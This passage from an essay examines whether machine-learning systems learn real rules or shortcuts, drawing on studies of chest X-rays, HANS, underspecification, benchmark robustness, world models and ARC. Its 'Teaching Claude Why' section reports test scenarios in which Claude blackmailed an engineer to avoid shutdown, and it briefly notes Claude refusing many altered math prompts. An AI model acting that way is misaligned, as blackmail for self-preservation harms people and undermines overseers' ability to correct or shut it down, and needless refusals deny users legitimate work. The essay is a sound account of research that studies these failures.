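Training may not correct this, even though the disease is visible in the scans. Suppose the classifier could also learn to read the lungs, with 85% accuracy for both ill and healthy patients. It would read 220 of A's scans as healthy, 85 from healthy patients and 135 from ill ones. Since most of those patients are ill, the most accurate policy is to answer "ill" anyway. At B, it is likewise to answer "healthy" whatever the reading. The readings add no right answers unless they are more than 90% accurate. (Real training programs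 usually also reward well-judged probabilities, so they would give the lungs some weight.) An engineer choosing by held-out accuracy would also prefer the mark detector, at 90%, to a classifier that only read the lungs, at 85%. Yet the lung reader would still score 85% in the new hospital if the disease looked the same there.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Something close to this has happened with real scans. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for an outside test. The three sources provided 158,323 X-rays in total. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

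The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test. When the researchers tested the network within one hospital at a time, so that recognising the hospital was no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

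A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check whether networks exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, a network trained on the group scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score at those hospitals rose to 0.899, while the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that the network scored higher at the first two hospitals by recognising which one each patient came from.

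The evidence that the network got worse at recognizing pneumonia in the lungs is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so scores there are uncertain by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 either way. In the main comparison, the network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling the hospitals' data did not obviously harm the network, but it made the held-out score a much worse guide to its performance elsewhere.

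Later researchers ran into the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. Models trained on data from a single region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer shortcuts, also did badly elsewhere. In 2024, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* reported that developers still often overlook the problem because they test on images from the source they trained on. Some teams now plan for it. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes models trained on one British dataset and tested on images from an independent hospital in Leeds and another in Spain.

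### A shortcut through sentences

In language, the shortcut can be a pattern of words. Researchers used to test language understanding with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. In both cases, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, so a model that answers "follows" whenever the words overlap like this gets the first case right and the second wrong.

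McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were learning this shortcut from MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 examples. They found that 2,158 of these examples supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. So they built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. One narrower version assumes that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".

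The researchers tested four models, including BERT, a language model from Google that was then among the best. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

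BERT probably had the information it needed, since it did well on other tests that required it to identify a verb's subject. Training on MNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference. This is a real example of the difficulty that model-based accounts of understanding face when a system contains a representation but doesn't use it.

Retraining with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS greatly improved the scores. To see whether the models had learned more than the new sentence patterns, McCoy and colleagues tested them on patterns left out of the extra examples. Sometimes the improvement carried over. But when the extra examples included many passive sentences from which the second sentence didn't follow, and none from which it did, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, assuming that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

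Newer models have overcome much of this. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a later model, DeBERTa-v3, scores 98.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that larger language models did poorly on HANS and similar tests when given only the question, but much better after seeing even one worked example. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, with ordinary training, still scores about 1% to 10% where the shortcuts fail. And *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scores about 92% on MNLI but 42.3% on the HANS pairs where the answer is "doesn't follow". So the 2019 failure came from particular models and their training, and it doesn't show that language models can't learn the right rule.

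### Identical training, different models

A shortcut like the hospital mark is predictable because it improves accuracy on the training scans, so every classifier trained on them is likely to learn it. Sometimes a good rule and a bad one fit the training data equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the final layer. All of the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores on the subject–object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

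*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The paper gives the example of forecasting an epidemic using a model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they remain infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and β = 0.7 and D = 2 give 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so both pairs fit the early weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

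The same pattern appeared in the paper's larger experiments on working systems. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

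A company that thoroughly tests a model and then retrains it can't assume the new copy will behave the same way, even if its held-out score is identical. Underspecification also affects current language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training in how to behave, but the models generalised to different values depending on the documents they had trained on earlier.

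### Rewording the questions

Researchers can check a benchmark for contamination by searching for copies of its questions online or by rewording the questions without changing the answers. If a model has only memorised the original wording, rewording should lower its score.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran two checks on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They searched for a sample of 513 questions online and found 13.8% of them along with their answers. They then took 100 questions and replaced the names of key things with indirect descriptions. Six models lost an average of 7 percentage points, though GPT-4o lost nothing. These figures are shaky because there were only about 17 questions per subject, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, got just 29% of the original questions right,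 which suggests that something was wrong with the set-up. They also estimated that contamination adds about 4 points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and then by 0.4, rather than measuring it.

Madaan and colleagues had better evidence on this point because they trained two of their models themselves and could search the training text. They compared scores on a whole benchmark with scores on only the questions that did not overlap with that text, and found virtually no inflation on HANS, MNLI and similar tests. This shows that finding a question's text in the training data is weak evidence that a model answered from memory, though scores on other benchmarks may still be inflated.

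Tests of stronger models have had mixed results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Paraphrase | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
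| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |

Paraphrasing the questions hardly hurt Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that it had not mainly memorised their wording. It seems to have had more trouble reading damaged text. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, and the paraphrases, which another language model wrote, may have been easier to read than the originals. Even so, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so small differences on a leaderboard mean little.

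Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes to problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. They spelled words backwards, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleaved two problems word by word, and told the models how to undo the change. Frontier models largely kept their accuracy, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, so its results reveal little about its mathematical ability. Models with publicly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Because the competition problems were already public, the test can't rule out that the successful models decoded them and then remembered the answers.

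AI models do worse when the change affects the right answer. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning (2026)* reports tests of eight models on scientific tasks. GPT-5.6 scored 96.4% on the unaltered tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.5, but its score fell by 31 points, more than GPT-5.5's, when a task rested on an invalid premise. When the researchers altered the data or statistics, all eight models lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy, but their progress through the tasks fell by less than 4 points, so they mostly carried on to a wrong answer. Similarly, the handshake formula still gives 45 after the justices have stopped shaking hands. OpenAI and others have since released stronger models, which may notice more of these changes.

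### Teaching Claude Why

Developers can respond to a failed test by training on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, reports what this achieved when the company tried to fix a fault in its Claude models. In fictional scenarios, Claude had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios.

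The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used responses in which the AI was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%, then to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models that Anthropic had trained differently.

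The researchers also tried a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These conversations were very different from the test, because the AI had no decision of its own to make. They improved the test score as much as the best of the larger sets did, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best in the audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers omitted a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

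Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The drop from 15% to 3% is fairly direct support, since the scenarios were similar and the main change was in the responses. The audit result is harder to interpret, because the advice conversations differed from the test-like scenarios in subject, format and amount of reasoning. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and a model that has learned to write good reasons may not be acting on them. The study does establish that training can bring a test score close to perfect without fixing the wider fault that the test was meant to detect. Such training can leave developers worse off, because the test no longer reveals the fault.

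### Would wider tests be enough?

Someone who thinks accurate output is enough can make a strong case that the original tests may just have been too narrow, since researchers discovered the failures in Indiana, on HANS, on pixelated photographs and in the audits by counting right and wrong answers. A wider test can also be stricter about what counts as success. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) counts a model's success on a problem it always solves as robust only if no type of rewriting lowers its accuracy by more than 10 points.

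People also fail under unfamiliar conditions. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 online workers, who averaged 76%, although workers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists who took the HANS test averaged 97%. In another experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some wrongly said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. If understanding required success in all conditions, nobody would understand English. But the workers' errors on HANS had a different pattern from the models'. The workers scored 75% when the second sentence followed from the first and 77% when it didn't, so they were probably not using the shortcuts. They found the sentences hard, whereas the models seem to have applied a different rule from the one the task required.

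The value of a wider test depends on whether future conditions will resemble the ones it samples. Suppose a health service picks 20 of its hospitals at random and the classifier does well in all of them. If the classifier would fail in at least one in seven of the service's hospitals, the chance of picking 20 without a failure would be under 5%, so the service can be fairly confident that the true proportion is lower. Testing more hospitals would strengthen that conclusion, but testing more scans from the same 20 wouldn't. A randomised trial could also measure whether patients benefit, and neither kind of test requires a view about whether the classifier understands lungs.

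But the service can sample only the conditions that exist now, and it may buy a different scanner next year. Testers can add other conditions, but only ones they think of. HANS exposed a shortcut because its designers had guessed what it might be. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's X-rays were stored with their colours inverted, and Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

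Evidence about how a system reaches its answers could help here. If engineers had good reason to believe that a classifier relied on the state of the lungs, they could expect it to work in an untested hospital as long as the disease looked the same there. Test scores support that prediction only indirectly, by making particular shortcuts less likely. Some shortcuts would go undetected even if the classifier were tested in every hospital in the country. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network might learn to look for the tube. It could do well wherever doctors use tubes but miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Testing it on patients without tubes would expose the fault, but only if the testers knew that the tube was a treatment and saw why that mattered.

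## Whether a system has learned the rule behind its data

A person who knows why nine justices exchange 36 handshakes can also work out how many games a chess league needs if each of its nine players meets every other once. The answer is again 36 because the two problems have the same structure. Researchers use the term "transfer" for applying something learned on one task to a different task with the same structure. When the lung classifier moved to a new hospital, the scans were unfamiliar but the task was the same. In a transfer test, the task changes too. A system that has learned the rule behind its data should have an advantage on the new task, while one that has learned only to get the old answers right may not.

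### Short descriptions

Information theory offers one explanation of why a rule learned from one set of data can be useful elsewhere. Suppose someone wants to send a string of 1,000 letters, each of them A or B. Sending them one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the letters alternate except in ten places, the sender can instead send the rule "repeat AB" and a list of the exceptions. If the rule takes 100 bits and the position of each exception takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the whole message takes about 200 bits.

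The general formula for the length of such a message is

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, which in this case is the rule. L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D to someone who already has the model, so it measures what the model leaves unexplained. An outcome that the model gives a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, which is one bit if the probability is 1/2 and three bits if it is 1/8. Good predictions therefore make L(D|M) small.

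A table of every observation accounts for all the data, but its L(M) is huge. A rule that is too crude has a small L(M) but leaves a long list of exceptions. The formula n(n − 1)/2 also scores better on this measure than the longer handshake formulas that fit the same ten totals, because it takes fewer bits to write down.

A short description is good evidence of a real pattern because few short descriptions exist. There are 2²⁰⁰ messages of 200 bits and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 letters, so at most one string in 2⁸⁰⁰ has a 200-bit description. A sender who finds one can be confident that it isn't luck and can reasonably expect the pattern to continue.

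The pattern a system has learned may still be the wrong one, like the scanner mark that the lung classifier relied on. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, acknowledge that a learner wants a model that leaves little unexplained in future data but can learn only from past data.

They illustrate the formula with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades cataloguing the positions of the planets, but his catalogue made no predictions. Johannes Kepler replaced it with three laws. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets further out take longer to go round. With these laws, anyone can reconstruct a planet's path from a few numbers.

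If the data are only planetary positions, Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation shorten the description little more than Kepler's laws do. But Newton's laws also cover tides and falling objects, and Kepler's don't. If D includes all of these, a person with only Kepler's laws has to list the tides and the falling objects separately, so Newton's description is much shorter overall. The deeper rule is therefore worth having when the range of tasks is wide. An astronomer who will only ever predict planetary positions, or a machine trained only to predict them, has little to gain from going beyond Kepler's laws.

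### Why understanding is not simply compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said that "comprehension is compression". Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop modern language models, has similarly argued that a model can't predict text very well without extracting facts about the world the text describes. To predict how a detective story ends, for example, it needs some grasp of who lied and why.

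Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression are closely linked but deny that they are the same. They hold a model-based account of understanding and say the right mental model makes prediction possible. People don't have to store what they can predict, so compression is a result of understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann's best argument is about a stenographer who copies out Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The copy is much shorter, but the stenographer has learned nothing about planets and can't predict where Venus will be next month. A program that makes .zip files is in the same position, since it works by finding repeated strings and common symbols. Both have found some structure, but only in the notation, not in how the planets move. So compression alone doesn't show which structure a system has found. A language model could have found the structure of the world or only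 that of the text.

A defender of Chaitin could reply that Kepler's compression is far better than the stenographer's, and that the best possible compression of enough data would have to capture how planets move. That may be true, but no actual system has found the best possible compression of anything so complicated, and the amount of compression doesn't show how a system achieved it.

Another of Queloz and Beckmann's examples seems weaker than the stenographer to methodical defenders of Chaitin's view. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single connective, ↑, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). This keeps the vocabulary very small but makes ordinary reasoning long-winded and hard to follow, which is a good reason not to identify understanding with a small L(M). But as Queloz and Beckmann point out, the total L(M) + L(D|M) already counts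 the extra length, so someone who identifies understanding with a small total can agree with them about ↑.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied whether a machine that predicts very accurately has found the rule behind its data. They used a case in which they knew the rule, a street map of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed a start, a destination and the compass directions from one intersection to the next. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths calculated with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks.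 None received a map.

For pairs of start and destination that weren't in the training data, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were possible on the real streets. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

The paper uses a version of Connect 4 to explain why legal moves are weak evidence. In this version, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

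So the researchers looked more than one move ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 on this test and the random-walk model 0.50, where 1 is perfect. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations should be possible after one and not the other. The shortest-path model identified only 20% of these, while the random-walk model identified nearly all of them.

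They also tried to draw a map from the random-walk model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

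Then they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that remained possible on the real streets.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path model | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random-walk model | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

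The shortest-path training routes average about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. Nearly all of the shortest-path model's routes were valid without detours, and the share of valid routes fell by about the same amount when detours were added. It seems that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

The random-walk model did much better, probably because random routes include wrong turns that efficient routes leave out. The same thing happened with the board game Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it, but one trained on randomly generated games still made almost only legal moves. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains that random players make even the bad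 moves that champions avoid.

The random-walk model now appears to have come close to recovering the street map, although Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the taxi models had. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal representations and found a faithful map that the model used to choose its moves. It went wrong mainly by losing track of its position, particularly when it had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, a situation it had almost never been in during training. When the researchers repeatedly reinforced the correct position inside the model, its success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The earlier comparison with random errors couldn't rule out this explanation, because a traveller who is mistaken about where they are takes turns that would be right somewhere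 else, not random ones.

But Beckmann and colleagues found only weak maps in the two models trained on shortest paths, which almost never reached their destinations in the detour test. So the model that navigated most efficiently in the original study does seem to have learned routes without learning the streets. Detours are a good test of whether a model is fragile, but they don't show whether it has a bad map or has lost track of its position on a good one.

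### Orbits and forces

A detour changes the conditions of a task, but the task is still to reach the destination. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a model a new task. They wanted to know whether a transformer that could predict orbits as Kepler did would also have learned something like Newton's law of gravitation, which relates the force F between two bodies to their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

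F = G m₁m₂/r²

The researchers first simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

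Next they fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of data for a different task. The input was still an orbit, but the output was now the force on the planet at each point. They supplied the true forces for 1% of the points in our solar system and had the model predict the rest. This should have been easy if the model had been using forces to predict orbits, but its answers were poor.

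Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A simple method that predicted each force from the most similar known cases recovered the correct law in all five samples, but it had been given the masses and relative positions directly.

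The researchers seem to have dealt with the possible objection that the test was impossible. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no model could work it out from a list of positions. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass didn't matter. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from each orbit that the model had to complete. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, one known force is enough to calculate the rest from the distances. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly affect each other's motion, and it did no better.

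The strange formulas deserve less weight. The search program could freely combine sines, cosines and a few other operations, and such a program will return some convoluted formula when predictions follow no simple law. The results are good evidence that the model's answers didn't follow Newton's law, but not that the model contained five laws of its own.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

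Forces are only one of many quantities that depend on Newton's laws, so a model might fail to predict them for reasons specific to that task. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some rules over others when more than one fits the data, as with the ten handshake totals. The probe gives a trained model many small, made-up tasks and checks how it predicts the missing data.

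The simplest example is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both leave it at position 2. For each task, the researchers toss a coin to assign 0 or 1 to each position, then label every sequence of moves with the value of the position where it ends. They fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They do this 100 times, each time starting from the original model with new coin tosses.

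The probe yields two measures:

- Respecting state is the probability that the model gives two sequences the same label if they end in the same position.
- Distinguishing state is 1 minus the probability that it gives them the same label if they end in different positions.

A model must both respect state and distinguish between states, because a model that labels everything 0 respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. They ran the same test on Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board.

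| Model | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer without the original training | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

The three trained models' scores on the probe are surprisingly low, given that all three chose legal moves every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. LSTM and Mamba-2 may have done better than the transformer on the line because they update a running summary as they read. Training the transformer on 20 million Othello games didn't raise either score.

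The models had instead learned, in part, which next moves are legal. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart (0.458) than boards with different legal moves (0.625). This makes sense because it was trained to predict moves, not to keep track of every piece.

The paper's transfer results are more encouraging than its probe. The researchers fine-tuned the Othello models to say which colour had more pieces on the board, a task that was not part of their original training. The transformer got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one that had never trained on Othello games. The original training therefore helped a great deal with a new task about the same board, although the probe suggests that the model hadn't organised its learning around the board. Across the models, higher probe scores tended to go with better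 transfer. It is safer to read a low score as a sign of patchy learning than as proof that a model has learned nothing about the state.

### What it took to get Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined why the orbital model failed and whether something about transformers prevents them from learning Newton's laws. They found that three changes were enough to produce a model that computed forces.

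Liu's team started with how the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it had to learn which places were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on r². Liu's team gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

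This created a new difficulty, because a model predicting a long path bases each prediction on the last, and small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew off. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slight errors. The resulting models predicted orbits better than those that used bins, but they were still Keplerian, in that their internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

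The change that produced Newton was to let the model use only the last two positions instead of the last 100. Newton's laws need no more than that. If a planet was at r₀ one step ago and is now at r₁, its next position is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

where Δt is the length of a step and a is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 in units where the acceleration is also 1, with steps of 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula puts it next at (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. With so short a memory, a model presumably finds it easier to compute the force than to fit an ellipse, and the force was now almost perfectly readable from its internal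 activity.

An ordinary transformer can therefore develop a representation of force if its inputs and memory suit the task. The original training did little to encourage this. In half of the training sequences, Vafa's team recorded positions only every six months. A planet like Mercury goes round the sun twice in that time, so nobody could have tracked it by calculating the force at each step.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the researchers chose the length of the memory knowing that Newton's laws need only two positions, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know what length to choose. Second, they tested for forces by looking inside the model, not by giving it a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that has found the mechanism will cope with situations unlike any in its training. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

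The models with the longer memory predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. An engineer who chose between these models by accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the ones that fit ellipses, as Kepler did, over the ones that calculate forces.

### Learning from a few examples

The taxi and orbital studies test whether a system has learned one particular rule. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new ones. He criticized ordinary benchmarks because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two people play chess equally well, but one has played a hundred games and the other a hundred thousand, the first is the better learner, and a tournament wouldn't reveal that. Chollet's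 measure rises with the difficulty of the new tasks a system masters and falls with the amount of prior knowledge and experience it needed.

His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, was an attempt to put this into practice. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, that all follow the same unstated rule. The solver gets one more input grid and must produce the matching output, with every square correct. Suppose that in each example the input has a shape to the left of a grey line, and the output has the same shape plus its mirror image on the right. Given a new shape, the solver should add its reflection. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each uses a different rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help much.

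The organisation ARC Prize now runs three versions. ARC-AGI-1 uses the original format, ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of the games without instructions on which GPT-6 Astra did so well. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
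| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The leading models have quickly come close to finishing the three tests. In summer 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2%. The lower half of the table shows that a model can solve nearly nine in ten of the original puzzles and almost none of the games, so skill at finding rules in one format doesn't guarantee the same skill in another.

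Some of the difference may come from the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, GPT-5.6, scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore mean that a system couldn't work out the rules, or that it worked them out and then lost that reasoning, much as the taxi model had a good map but lost track of its location.

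The high scores are strong evidence that these models can find and apply rules that are new to them, which is a large part of what Chollet wanted to test. (Whether a model that produces the right grid has found the intended rule is a separate question.) But the scores don't show how efficiently the models learn, in Chollet's sense, because a percentage doesn't account for prior experience. The models trained on vast amounts of text, and their developers don't publish how much the models practiced on similar puzzles.

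ARC Prize takes some account of cost. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000, but the organisation's annual contest limits entries to a much smaller computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the results announced on 4 December, and that the best reached 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. This is a remarkable improvement in how efficiently systems solve the puzzles, but Chollet's measure also counts what they had to learn beforehand.

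### From small models to large ones

The taxi and orbital models each learned one thing from one kind of data, so it is unclear how much the findings about them apply to the large general models at the top of the ARC table.

There is some evidence that large models have had the same weakness. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could be added to each set, and scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

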